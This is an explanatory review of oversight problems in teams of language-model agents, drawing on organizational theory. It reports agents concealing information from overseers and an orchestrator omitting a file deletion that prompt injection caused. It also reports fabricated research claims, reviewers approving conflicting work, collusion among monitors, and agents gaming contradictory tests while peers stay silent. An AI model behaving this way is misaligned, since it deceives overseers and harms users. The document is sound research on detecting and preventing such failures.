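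Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better than single agents on the business goal but worse on ethics, which the researchers measured as adherence to Anthropic's published principles for Claude. In the consultancy tasks, teams' proposals scored 0.55 higher for business value and 0.48 lower for ethics, on scales from 0 to 1. The ethics gap was smaller in the software tasks, at about 0.15. Shen and colleagues' summary of the work gives the example of a bank that wanted higher profits from consumer loans. The single agent refused to target the most profitable customers, who were often poor, and proposed programs to improve customers' finances. It scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics. The team proposed finding customers by low-income postal area and keeping them refinancing, and it scored 0.8 on business and 0.35 on ethics.

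Language models graded the consultancy proposals and may have rewarded cautious wording. The researchers therefore asked members of the public to rate 74 proposals by what would happen if someone carried them out, without telling them who wrote each one. The raters also favored the single agents, by 0.72 to 0.38. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earns a high ethics score, but about 78 percent of the gap remained after the researchers excluded refusals.

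They then sampled 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents in hierarchical, hub-and-spoke, flat or random arrangements. Structure made little difference, though hierarchies and hubs scored slightly lower on both business value and ethics. The share of agents prompted to ignore ethics mattered much more. Even a few such agents lowered a team's ethics score without a matching gain in business value.

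This evidence against structure is weaker than it sounds, because every version of the consultancy, even the flat ones, sent its work through a communication director who wrote the final proposal. The sampling also covered only the consultancy. The software team always had a manager and coders, and only its size varied. An agent working alone scored about 0.95 on ethics, while teams of two, four and eight all scored between about 0.75 and 0.85, with most of the drop occurring between one agent and two.

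### How dividing a task loses a constraint

Suppose the human in the running example asks for faster refunds and adds that no customer may receive the same refund twice. The orchestrator tells one worker to move refunds to a quicker payment service and another to retry any refund that doesn't go through, but it doesn't include the rule against double payment in either assignment. Both workers do exactly what they were assigned. The new service then pays a customer but is slow to confirm the payment, so the retry begins and the customer gets the money twice.

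Copying the rule against double payment might not have been enough, because the rule applies to the parts in combination. A worker can obey some constraints alone if it knows about them, such as a ban on logging card numbers. With double payment, each worker could test its own code, find no violation and truthfully report that it had kept the rule. Only an agent that has both pieces of code and the original request can see the violation.

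Shen and colleagues found that consultancy agents with broad roles tended to raise ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as searching the web or projecting revenue, contributed without considering them. An agent working alone saw the whole problem and reasoned explicitly about ethics. In the news task, 30 of 50 single-agent programs combined a language model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as filters for sensational headlines, while 37 of 50 team programs relied on a language model without such safeguards.

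The instance comes from one run of the news task. The request was for the most-read 50 articles with less than 5 percent misinformation. A single agent ranked articles by

score = engagement × (1 − 0.7 × misinformation risk),

so a story that was almost certainly false lost about 70 percent of its score. In the team's program, one agent wrote documentation that gave reducing misinformation as a goal, and another wrote the ranking code, which used

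priority = 0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence.

If the program rates two stories with the same confidence, 0.8, a story with a misinformation score of 0.9 gets a priority of 0.87 and one with a score of 0.1 gets 0.31, so the false story goes to the top. Misinformation made up 88 percent of the team's 50 recommendations and 20 percent of the single agent's, both over the limit.

The team's formula would be a sensible way to order articles for a human moderator to inspect, with the most suspicious first. It became harmful when another part of the program used that order for recommendations. An overseer who read only the documentation would have approved the program, and one who read only the ranking code might have mistaken it for a moderation tool. Neither agent need have intended harm or broken its instructions, so a search for a guilty agent would find none. The overseer has to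 compare the finished product with the original request, and in this case looking at the 50 recommended articles would have been enough to reveal the problem.

Some agents noticed problems, but their objections did not change the outcome. In the consultancy, agents with narrow tasks ignored emails that raised ethical concerns and left the senders out of later messages. They did the same to agents that refused to take part, so the director who wrote the proposal heard mainly from agents that had carried on. The team's diagram still linked objectors to their colleagues, but nobody used those links, which is another reason to draw a team's network from its message logs instead of its design. In other cases, colleagues responded to a concern by adding a note about compliance but kept the harmful recommendation.

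The software team's reviewers also let bad work through. In one run, a coder wrote an evaluation script that maximized misinformation, then asked the agent that had built the ranking engine to approve it. That agent had written a more balanced method, but it approved the script without mentioning the conflict. More generally, reviewers ran the existing tests and approved the ticket without comparing the new work with their own. Shen and colleagues suggest that having a reviewer may even weaken the checks an agent would otherwise apply to its own work. Their reading of the transcripts makes this plausible, but they did not test it by removing the reviewers.

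### A newer model closed some of the gap

The choice of model mattered more than how the team was arranged. The researchers repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety in agentic work. The table shows, for each model, how much lower teams scored on ethics than single agents.

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
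| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

In the first two rows, the newer model nearly closed the gap between teams and single agents. In the news task, both improved by about 0.21, so the gap stayed the same. A better model can therefore make a team's work more acceptable without making the team as careful as its members are alone. It is unclear why the gap persisted in the news task. The reason may be that the consultancy requests are openly troubling, so a more careful model will recognize the problem from almost any part of the job, whereas a ranking formula looks harmless until it is combined with the rest of the program. The sepsis task fits this explanation less well, because its danger also comes from the details of the code.

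Claude Sonnet 4 showed a large gap like that of Opus 4.1. OpenAI's models showed no clear gap, but that does not mean their teams were safer. Single GPT-4.1 agents already scored low on ethics, which left little room for a team to do worse, and GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send emails in the right format, so their teams barely functioned. The researchers also graded OpenAI's models against the company's own published specification, and teams and single agents differed in only some of the scenarios. All these models are older than the ones companies now deploy, and the results for Opus 4.5 suggest that the size of the gap may not carry over to newer models.

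### Why the experiments disagree

The three studies varied different things, and a different variable explains each result.

| Experiment | What went wrong | Arrangement that did best | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | One worker made errors | Hierarchical | Parallel attempts, judged by an agent that was never faulty |
| Zhou and colleagues | A message was lost or damaged | "Flat", with a second route | An independent path around the damage |
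| Shen and colleagues | Nothing planted; goals conflicted | No clear winner | The model, and the division of the task |

Parallel attempts and independent paths both work because they give the agent that makes the final decision a version of the information that the fault did not affect. Both fail when the versions share a source, and adding agents or links offers little protection if every agent starts from the same mistake. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) tested this with questions that require an agent to combine facts from several documents. Six multi-agent workflows lost on average about 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy when a false statement reached only one agent, and 16 to 27 points when the same kind of error was in the input that all the agents shared.

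That may also be why structure made so little difference in the consultancy. All the agents in a team ran on the same model and served the same client's goal, so they shared the same tendencies and were not very independent sources for one another. Changing the model changed those tendencies in every agent at once. But better judgment doesn't help a model that never receives the evidence, and in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, structure mattered more than the model. Switching to another model rescued only 0.2 to 4.5 percent of failed runs, while switching to the flat arrangement rescued 19 to 27 percent.

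The position of the faulty agent can matter more than the choice of structure. The clearest example is the star network tested by Zheng and colleagues, which did far worse on safety questions when the faulty agent was at the center. Two sound studies can therefore support opposite conclusions about hierarchies if one puts the faulty agent at the edge and the other puts it at the center. The effect of a structure also depends on the task, since accuracy on mathematics varied only between 69 and 87 percent across all the arrangements Zheng and colleagues tried.

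An error may spread through either kind of team given enough rounds of messages. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) tracked errors through several network arrangements and found that they eventually reached all of a star network and 98 percent of a fully connected mesh. They spread quickly through the star's hub and more slowly among the mesh's peers, so in that setting the decentralized team gave an observer more time to step in, though it had almost no natural limit on the damage.

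Neither arrangement is safer in general, and Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, found that neither is generally better at the work. They compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, structure and task, without planting any faults. On financial analysis, teams with an orchestrator scored 81 percent higher than a single agent, and teams of peers scored 75 percent higher. On web research, teams of peers scored 9 percent higher than a single agent, and orchestrated teams scored only slightly higher. On step-by-step planning in the game Minecraft, both kinds of team did far worse than a single agent.

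That study's "error amplification" figure estimates the extra work that coordination failures create, based on the text the agents produce. It was 4.4 for teams with an orchestrator, 7.8 for peers who debate, and 17.2 for agents that work separately and have their outputs joined without any comparison. This is weaker evidence for hierarchy than it looks, because the figure doesn't measure how many mistakes a team delivers. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. After Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of a team, such as its efficiency, error amplification did not significantly predict success.

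Structure more clearly affects the kind of failure an overseer should expect. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) compared records of failed runs from four arrangements and found that the types of failure differed far more than chance would explain. In layered pipelines, facts from early stages tended to disappear before they reached later ones. In teams that shared a board of notes, later readers reinterpreted earlier entries without telling anyone. The first problem calls for a check that the original facts are still present at the end, and the second calls for a record of what each entry meant when its author wrote it.

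The layered team of seven could behave like any of these cases without a change to its organization chart. If a middle manager gives both of its workers the same refund problem and compares their solutions, a faulty worker's solution gets the kind of check that protected MAD, but two workers do the job of one. If the manager gives each worker half of the problem, it depends on a single report for each half, like the supervisor in Zhou and colleagues' hierarchy. And if the orchestrator leaves the rule against double payment out of both assignments, the two solutions may match and still break the rule.

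## What can a misbehaving coordinator or middle manager conceal?

Workers learn about the task from the orchestrator's assignments, and the human learns about the work from its final report, so an orchestrator can conceal more than any worker can. If it leaves the human's rule against double payment out of both workers' assignments, neither worker learns that the rule exists, and the human has no reason to suspect that they never received it. The assignments would look the same whether the orchestrator dropped the rule by accident or on purpose.

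### What an orchestrator controls

The orchestrator makes four kinds of decision, and each one hides something from the workers below and from the human above.

| Decision | What a worker can't see | What the human can't see | What would bring a problem into view |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to divide the task | How the parts combine | What each part omits | Reading all the assignments together |
| What to tell each worker | The original request | The wording of the assignments | Sending every worker the request itself |
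| Which results to keep | What happened to its report | The results that the orchestrator dropped | A stored copy of every report |
| What the final report contains | The report | The work behind it | Comparing the report with the work |

Splitting up a task can hide its purpose from the agents working on it. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group known as GTG-1002 had Claude split the campaign into subtasks that looked harmless, and other Claude agents carried them out. The bad intent came from people, not the coordinating agent, but the workers were in the same position as they would be under a misaligned orchestrator, because an agent can refuse to do harm only if it recognizes the harm. Anthropic's monitoring also failed. Anderson cites research showing that a monitor that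 follows one agent at a time misses this kind of harm, so an overseer has to look at the whole set of assignments.

Workers may also be slow to question what an orchestrator tells them. OpenAI trains models to work as subagents under an orchestrator, and according to Anderson, the company believes this training played an important role in making its agents defer to other agents. Such deference makes workers useful to a sound orchestrator, but it would also make them less able to serve as a check on an orchestrator that misbehaves.

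In one run from *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, a benchmark from September 2026, a user wanted a summary of a page about programming, and the page contained a planted instruction to delete a file. One worker deleted the file and returned the summary. A second worker, whose job was to verify the first, confirmed the contents of the page and carried out the same deletion. The orchestrator adopted both wrong responses, although the record of the run contradicted them. Its final answer summarized the page adequately but didn't mention the deletion, so the user had no sign that a file was missing.

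A final report can also describe research that never took place. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) examines records of agent teams and describes an orchestrator that planned four steps to retrieve information, carried out none of them, and answered from what it said it knew "from the literature". The plan and the answer would both have looked reasonable to a reader, and the problem was visible only because the log showed nothing between them.

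### A middle manager filters in both directions

A middle manager makes the same four decisions for its own branch, and it also reports to an agent that may believe what it says. Suppose the orchestrator passes on the rule against double payment, but the middle manager leaves it out of the workers' assignments. One worker notices that a slow confirmation could trigger a second refund and mentions this in its handoff report. The middle manager then tells the orchestrator only that the retry feature is finished. The orchestrator could identify the violation if it saw the worker's warning, and so could the worker if it knew the rule.

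The orchestrator will now repeat the false assurance in good faith. If the human asks it about refunds, it will answer honestly and consistently, and its record will show that it relayed the rule correctly. Questioning the agent at the top of a hierarchy therefore reveals little about a fault in a middle manager.

In the layered team of seven, a middle manager has the same betweenness as the orchestrator but directs only two of the four workers, so it can usually do less damage. It is also easier to check, because its superior is an agent that could read all the code and messages from the manager's branch in minutes, while the orchestrator's superior is a human who reads one report.

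### How much gets lost between layers

Even honest managers lose part of what they pass on. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, argued that such losses limit how large a firm can usefully grow. He defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. His evidence came from experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which each person retold a passage or redrew a picture from the previous person's version. After eighteen people had redrawn an owl, it was recognizably a cat. People who retold passages often changed them drastically while believing they had kept everything important. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) sets out Williamson's argument and extends it.

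If a hierarchy has N workers and every superior directs s subordinates (the span of control), the number of levels is

n = logₛ N + 1.

If each step down keeps a share a of what the superior intended, the share that reaches the workers is

A = aⁿ⁻¹.

In a hierarchy with four levels, instructions are passed down three times. If each step preserves 90 percent of the intent it receives, the workers carry out 0.9³, or 73 percent, of what the top intended. With 64 workers, giving each superior more subordinates reduces the number of levels but leaves each subordinate with less of its superior's attention.

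| Span | Levels | Agents above the workers | Intentions kept | Share of a superior's attention for each subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 21 | 73% | One quarter |
| 8 | 3 | 9 | 81% | One eighth |
| 64 | 2 | 1 | 90% | One sixty-fourth |

The table favors the widest team because it assumes that a superior with 64 subordinates instructs each of them as well as a superior with four. Williamson expected instructions to become less detailed as the number of subordinates grows. The single orchestrator beats the four-level hierarchy only if its one step keeps more than 73 percent, and the three-level hierarchy only if it keeps more than 81 percent. The best span depends on how quickly this share falls as subordinates are added, which nobody appears to have measured for language-model agents.

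*The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* weighs managers' wages against the cost of slow decisions, and concludes that managers nearer the bottom of a hierarchy should have more direct subordinates. As wages become less important, the best number of subordinates becomes more similar across levels. The argument for giving the lowest managers the most subordinates is therefore weaker for AI agents than for a firm when the agents cost little to run and delay is expensive. But the model doesn't include misconduct, so an overseer can't use it to work out which span is safest.

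Williamson's main assumption, that each level works from the version it received from the level above, need not hold for agents, because software can send every worker the human's exact words, however many levels lie between them. In a later dispute about the model, the economists Marris and Mueller argued that good monitoring could correct errors along the way, and van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn replied that no copy can be more faithful than its original. That reply is sound if the original is gone, as in a spoken chain, but an agent that can open the stored request can repair a mistake its manager introduced.

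Reports going up are harder to protect. Logs preserve every worker's actions, but the human can't read them all, so some agent still has to condense them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn call an organization uncontrollable when its superior lacks the information to diagnose a problem and so can't act effectively against it. In their simulation, every hierarchy eventually becomes uncontrollable, even in a stable environment. The simulation makes assumptions about how communication between people deteriorates, so it is not a forecast for agents. Still, a human who reads only final reports could easily know that customers are complaining about refunds but be unable to tell which part of the team is responsible. The logs can help the human find out, an option many firms don't have, provided that the human knows what to look for.

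The formula also treats all losses alike, which is its most serious limitation for studying misconduct. A middle manager could pass on 99 percent of its instructions but omit the sentence about double payment, and Williamson's measure would still rate it as excellent. An overseer who samples a manager's messages and finds them accurate on average learns much more about the manager's competence than about its honesty. The overseer would learn more by listing the few constraints that matter most and checking that each one reached the workers.

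### Who really decides

A human's right to overrule an agent helps little if the human doesn't know when to use it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate each investigate a set of possible projects. The superior learns what every project would yield with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. An informed superior chooses the project that the superior likes best. If only the subordinate is informed, the subordinate proposes its own favorite and the superior approves it, since a blind choice could turn out worse. Let B be the superior's gain from its own favorite, and let α (alpha) be the fraction of B that it can expect from the subordinate's favorite. Before the cost of investigating,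 the superior can expect

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

Suppose a human supervises an orchestrator and understands one decision in ten, while the orchestrator understands nine in ten. The human has formal authority over every decision but makes only 10 percent of them. The orchestrator makes 81 percent (0.9 × 0.9), and in the other 9 percent neither knows enough to choose. The same reasoning applies one level down, so a middle manager that knows the refund code better than the orchestrator does can decide how refunds work just by making proposals.

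The model also shows how trust reduces checking. The benefit to the superior of raising E is proportional to

(1 − α × e) × B.

With e at 0.9, this is 0.55B if the superior believes α is 0.5, but only 0.145B if it believes α is 0.95. A human who is confident that the orchestrator is aligned therefore has about a quarter as much reason to investigate. Aghion and Tirole assume that both sides know α. But a human may overestimate α when the orchestrator is misaligned, and would then have little reason to check even though checking would be especially useful.

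A subordinate can have a reason to keep its superior uninformed. Suppose the superior's favorite project would give the subordinate a fraction β of its greatest possible benefit. If the superior becomes informed, the subordinate gets β. If the superior stays uninformed, the subordinate gets its own way, and so the full benefit, with probability e. The subordinate therefore gains from sharing what it knows only if β is greater than e. A manager that understands nine decisions in ten (e = 0.9) would do better to withhold information even if β were 0.8, a fairly high level of agreement. Silence from a well-informed manager is thus weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

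Approving an unexamined proposal makes sense in the model because the subordinate's favorite project is no worse for the superior than doing nothing. A human can't assume that about a misaligned agent's proposal. Aghion and Tirole mention that when some project would do harm, the superior can withhold approval until the subordinate supplies verifiable information that rules out the harm. In the running example, the human could refuse to accept the payment code without results from a separate test server showing that a slow confirmation doesn't cause a second refund.

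The model also assumes that interference discourages initiative, because a person who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding good projects. AI agents follow their instructions for other reasons, so supervision may reduce their effort only slightly or not at all. An orchestrator also reads quickly, so it can raise its own E by opening its managers' files. This helps the human much less, because the human still reads at a person's speed and is still the only check on the orchestrator.

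### A supervisor who sides with the supervised

A middle manager is supposed to report on its workers. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, by the economist Jean Tirole (1985), examines what happens when a supervisor and a worker cooperate against the principal who employs them both. In the main example, a worker makes pieces, some of them faulty. A production engineer inspects a sample and reports the number of faults to the principal, who can see only that the pieces arrived. If the engineer earns a fixed wage and has no private dealings with the worker, the engineer gains nothing by lying, and the principal learns everything the engineer learned.

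Private dealings between the worker and the engineer change this. Suppose the principal pays the worker 100 for a clean sample and 60 for a faulty one. A false report is worth 40 to the worker, who can share the money with the engineer. The engineer will report every sample clean whatever its condition, so the principal might as well not employ the engineer. Tirole notes that this result is extreme. The engineer can still be useful if the principal can observe something else that depends on quality, such as how many pieces customers return.

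The supervisor may not need to lie. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add the possibility that a supervisor accepts a payment to stop monitoring. If an AI manager stopped checking other agents' work, its log would contain no false statements. An overseer would have to notice the missing inspections, which is possible only with a record of what the manager opened as well as what it wrote.

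A coalition doesn't need money. Tirole expected most hidden payments to take some other form, and cites studies in which foremen at the French tobacco monopoly usually sided with their workers. Bribery is a less natural worry among AI agents than in a factory, because agents don't earn wages and software can record every message between them. But two agents that run on the same model may side with each other without exchanging anything, because they share the same tendencies. Anderson therefore recommends that monitors always be different models from the agents they watch, ideally from a different model family.

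Tirole also argues that long relationships help coalitions last, which may explain why organizations bring in consultants and move civil servants between posts. Replacing a manager with a fresh copy of the same model would clear the manager's context, including any understanding it had reached with its workers, but would leave those shared tendencies in place.

Full logging does change one important part of the theory, because logs can supply "hard" information, the kind that others can verify. Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, shows that in a similar model, collusion costs the principal nothing extra if the supervisor's report is hard information. A log can show which files a worker changed and which tests it ran, but a manager's opinion that a refund check was redundant remains soft, even if the log preserves every word of it. Overseers get the most protection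 by asking managers for hard evidence and treating their judgments as untested claims.

### Structural secrecy

A hierarchy can also hide how serious a known problem is. NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 because seals in its booster rockets failed, and it lost Columbia in 2003 after a piece of foam struck it. Engineers and top management had known about damage to the seals and falling foam for years before the accidents. In *System Effects*, Vaughan attributes the failure to stop the flights to what she calls structural secrecy, in which an organization's structure and its overseers' dependence on others for information obscure the seriousness of a problem.

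NASA's four-tier review before each launch was formal, adversarial and open to all, but it added very little to what the project groups had already decided. Top administrators relied on those groups for engineering analysis. Each time a group judged the damage acceptable, it sent its evidence and conclusion up together, and these became the basis for the next judgment. NASA's own safety staff could not run independent tests that might have challenged the groups, and an outside panel was more independent but inspected only occasionally.

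Vaughan began the research expecting to find misconduct, but she concluded that the Challenger launch was a mistake. *Theorizing disaster* (2004) describes her discovery that actions the official investigation had called rule violations fully complied with NASA's rules. The investigation also lost information and context when its staff briefed the commissioners on the 160 long interviews they had conducted. Fifteen working engineers had joined the conference call on the night before the launch, but only the seven who opposed launching testified in public. Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who had objected most strongly, disliked Vaughan's account because it made the participants "sound like puppets".

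To an overseer of agents, a middle manager acting in bad faith could look just like NASA's honest engineers, because both would describe an anomaly as acceptable and pass the description up. Full logs would not be enough to tell them apart, since NASA's managers already had the facts but lacked an independent view of what those facts meant. An orchestrator that reads fifty reports calling duplicate refunds "expected during testing" lacks a similar independent view, and reading faster would not provide one. A remedy is easier with agents than with people, because an overseer can give a separate agent the raw records without the earlier conclusions and have it run its own tests as often as necessary.

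### An experiment with a hidden orchestrator

Most of this theory concerns people. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) tested one aspect of it on language models by varying whether workers knew they had a coordinator. Teams of five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents completed 365 runs, each with a visible leader, a hidden orchestrator or no leader. The visible leader sent summaries under its own name. The hidden orchestrator edited and redistributed messages, which reached the workers under the heading "Team policy has been updated". In half the conditions, all the agents received long ethical instructions.

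In one task, an automated system put the group under growing pressure to do objectionable things, ending with a demand to choose a member to expel into freezing weather. In the other, the group reviewed a software specification that contained a contradiction, a security flaw and a privacy problem. Agents could speak publicly or write text that only the researcher saw.

In the software review, the arrangement made no difference. Teams found at least one problem in all 125 runs with planted errors, and found each of the three errors in at least 98 percent of runs. In the pressure task, the private text differed between arrangements. The table gives averages for the teams with long ethical instructions.

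| Role | Share of actions that were private text | Words spoken publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Visible leader | 21.5% | 1,433 |
| Worker with a visible leader | 5.4% | 1,238 |
| Hidden orchestrator | 43.7% | 981 |
| Worker with a hidden orchestrator | 11.2% | 1,143 |
| Peer | 6.1% | 1,336 |

Fukui's evidence is too weak to support the conclusion that hidden orchestration distorts agents' internal states in a way that tests of their output can't detect. The private text comes from one task and the perfect scores from another, so no run showed disturbed private text alongside flawless work. The hidden orchestrator also read in its instructions that its statements were "not directly visible to members", so it had an obvious reason to say less in public and write more in private, even if it wasn't distressed.

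The measures are also weak. Fukui's "dissociation index" combines the share of private text with counts of protective and sexual keywords, and nobody checked systematically whether the keywords measure what they are meant to. The index rises with protective language, although the paper's title treats a loss of protective behavior as the danger. The software review's scores also came from keyword counts. All 60 runs with a clean specification registered at least one hit, so a perfect score for finding "at least one problem" means little. The scores for individual errors are more convincing, because words related to the contradiction and the security flaw were several times as common when those errors were present.

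The study has one author and one main model, and Fukui found the large gap between orchestrators and workers only after looking at the data. The most important limitation is that no agent was misaligned by design. The hidden orchestrator had only its own existence to conceal, so the experiment can't show whether private text would reveal an orchestrator that was hiding something more.

In a small check within the study, Fukui searched the public and private text of workers under the hidden orchestrator for signs that they suspected a coordinator. All 16 hits were false alarms, such as a mention of political censorship. The workers apparently took the edited messages as ordinary policy. A keyword search could miss a vaguely worded suspicion, but the result fits the evidence that agents seldom question where their instructions come from. Labeling each message with its true author and keeping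 the unedited version would at least give workers information they could use to question a message.

### Few experiments put the fault at the top

Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 involve a misbehaving orchestrator, and security work often assumes that the orchestrator can be trusted. *Kaer* (2026), a system that lets agent teams revise their plans safely, assumes that any worker may be malicious and try to manipulate the planner through the results it returns. It treats the orchestrator and the planner as trusted, and the orchestrator carries out a plan only after the plan passes a policy check. This is a reasonable defense against malicious workers, but it doesn't protect against an orchestrator that skips the check.

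Other studies found failures in orchestrators that had not been set up to misbehave. The orchestrator in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* did not mention a deletion that its workers had carried out, and *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* found that orchestrators accepted a single worker's result without comparison in 53 percent of the records it examined. These failures show that bad work can easily pass through an orchestrator that isn't trying to hide it.

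The closest tests of a fault at the center come from Zheng and colleagues, who put a weaker model there, and Abedini and colleagues, who used a stubborn one. Both measured how far the group's answers moved. Neither gave the central agent a task to divide, workers to brief or a report to write for a human, so they didn't test whether anyone would notice its misbehavior in that work. An experiment to test this would give an orchestrator a hidden aim, known to the experimenters, in a harmless test environment and record whether the workers, a monitor or the human noticed, and from what evidence.

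## How can misbehavior go unnoticed among equals?

If one of the seven peers removes the refund check from shared code, any of the other six could notice. The removal can still go unreported, because objecting may be nobody's job. The one agent that knows why the check matters may also fail to convince the others, or the peers may be following an informal leader that wants it removed.

### When anyone could object and nobody has to

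The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modeled this kind of silence in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. Each of n people receives a benefit b if at least one of them acts, and anyone who acts gives up a smaller amount c. Each would act if alone, but would rather leave it to someone else.

Suppose everyone stays passive with the same probability q. Acting is worth b − c for certain. Waiting is worth b unless the other n − 1 people all wait too, so its average value is b × (1 − qⁿ⁻¹). In equilibrium neither choice is better, which makes qⁿ⁻¹ equal to c/b. The chance that nobody acts is then

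qⁿ = (c/b)^(n/(n − 1)).

The table gives the results when the cost is a fifth of the benefit.

| Group size | Chance that a given member acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |

A larger group has more witnesses, but it is less likely that any of them will respond. As the group grows, the chance that no one responds rises toward 20 percent, the ratio of cost to benefit, but never exceeds it.

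The best-known evidence on human silence comes from an experiment that the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané published in 1968. Participants heard what sounded like another person having a seizure over an intercom. Among those who believed nobody else could hear, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 percent of those who believed four others were listening. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) uses the 31 percent figure as a benchmark for simulated people. The usual explanation is diffusion of responsibility, meaning that each bystander feels less responsible when more are present.

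But the victim may not be much worse off. If five real bystanders each had an independent 31 percent chance of helping, at least one would help 84 percent of the time, about as often as a lone bystander. Later researchers also questioned how far the effect extends beyond the laboratory. The research had been prompted by a story that 38 people watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York and did nothing, but Manning, Levine and Collins showed in 2007 that there was little evidence for it. In 2020, Philpot and colleagues examined security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in three countries. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten conflicts, and intervention was more likely when more people were present. Unlike Darley and Latané's participants, people on a street can see whether anyone has stepped in.

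The volunteer's dilemma is a doubtful model of AI agents. An agent that objects doesn't risk injury or a career, and if c is zero, the formula predicts that somebody always acts. Objecting might still use up an agent's time or budget. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) sets up a trade-off of this kind, where an agent either works on its own question or makes a query that only helps to protect another agent's case. But an agent may not weigh such trade-offs at all. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) points out that when a group consists entirely of copies of one model, agents that respond to the stakes can behave just like agents that follow a fixed rule. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports a bystander effect in language models, but it measured how models respond when they expect others to be present, and the models didn't actually exchange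 messages.

The formula also assumes that people decide independently, but copies of one model tend to make the same choice. If each of six peers has a one-in-ten chance of objecting, all six stay silent 53 percent of the time when they decide independently and 90 percent of the time when they always make the same choice.

### Agents that keep to their own part

A better explanation for agents' silence is that they treat problems outside their assignment as someone else's. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues tested this in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) on the sepsis and news tasks that Shen and colleagues had used. Their standard team had a project manager and eight coders who could not message one another. In the sepsis task, the safety score was the share of patients with sepsis whom the finished program selected for treatment.

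With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, teams' programs scored 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and no more than about 5 with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1. Shen and colleagues had found the gap nearly closed with Opus 4.5, but it did not shrink steadily in later models. It did not grow steadily either, since on the news task Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points.

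To find out why, the researchers had another model read each run's transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, whether any had discovered that it would harm patients, and whether any had then tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did each of these less often than single agents, even though any of a team's nine agents could have done them. Some agents that saw the harm passed responsibility to a colleague, explained the problem away or ignored it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the gap shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for testing, discovery and attempted fixes.

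This is fairly strong evidence for the sepsis task, but the model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome. That may have biased its judgments, although it had to support each one with a quotation. On the news task, the three behaviors consistently explained part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

One attempted remedy was to tell every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any safety problem it saw. This did not close the gap on the sepsis task. Making one coder responsible for safety and letting it change any file worked much better, though not with every model. The most reliable remedy combined this with a written safety specification. A group chat helped somewhat with two models.

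The standard team was a hub with workers, so these results are more about how duties are assigned than about the absence of a boss. They suggest that a flat team should assign one member to check the whole product, even though this gives that member more authority than its peers. Making every agent intervene everywhere would be risky, since agents that freely rewrite their colleagues' work can also do harm.

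An overseer can't rely on asking agents how responsible they feel to detect misbehavior among equals. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found that what agents said about responsibility was largely unrelated to how far they compromised with a partner.

### What peers do when one of them admits to cheating

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) studied agents that were real peers. Each of its 420 teams had three agents running on the same model and a scripted fourth member, all sharing a chat. Each agent had its own coding task, in which one of the five tests contradicted the written instructions, so no program that followed the instructions could pass them all. In a third of the teams, the scripted peer said that it had cheated to pass the contradictory test and that everyone did it. In another third, it said that it had left the test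 failing and explained why in its report. In the rest, it said nothing.

In 140 teams, an agent admitted to its peers that it had cheated. Of the 420 peers, 332 read the message, but peers posted anything at all in only 9 teams, and only two agents challenged the cheat. The agents' instructions not to discuss their tasks with one another partly explain this silence.

More agents told the user, with about 30 percent mentioning the peer's cheating in their final reports. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 108 of these 126 disclosures, reporting the cheating between 87 and 97 percent of the time. The other five models reported it between 0 and 20 percent of the time. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, never opened the message, so its low rate doesn't show whether it would have reported the cheating.

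Who reads the individual reports therefore matters a great deal to an overseer. Every agent in this experiment wrote to the user, but in the running example only one peer does, and that peer could be the one the others want to warn about.

The confession also affected whether other agents cheated. The cheating rate was 62.9 percent with a silent peer, 66.2 percent after the confession and 55.7 percent after an honest message. The effect varied widely between models, some of which always or never cheated. Among agents running on DeepSeek V4 Pro, the rates were 78, 98 and 45 percent, in the same order. After the confession, cheating agents were also about four times as likely to describe cheating as normal (13.7 against 3.4 percent), and they often called it the team's norm, although only one peer had confessed.

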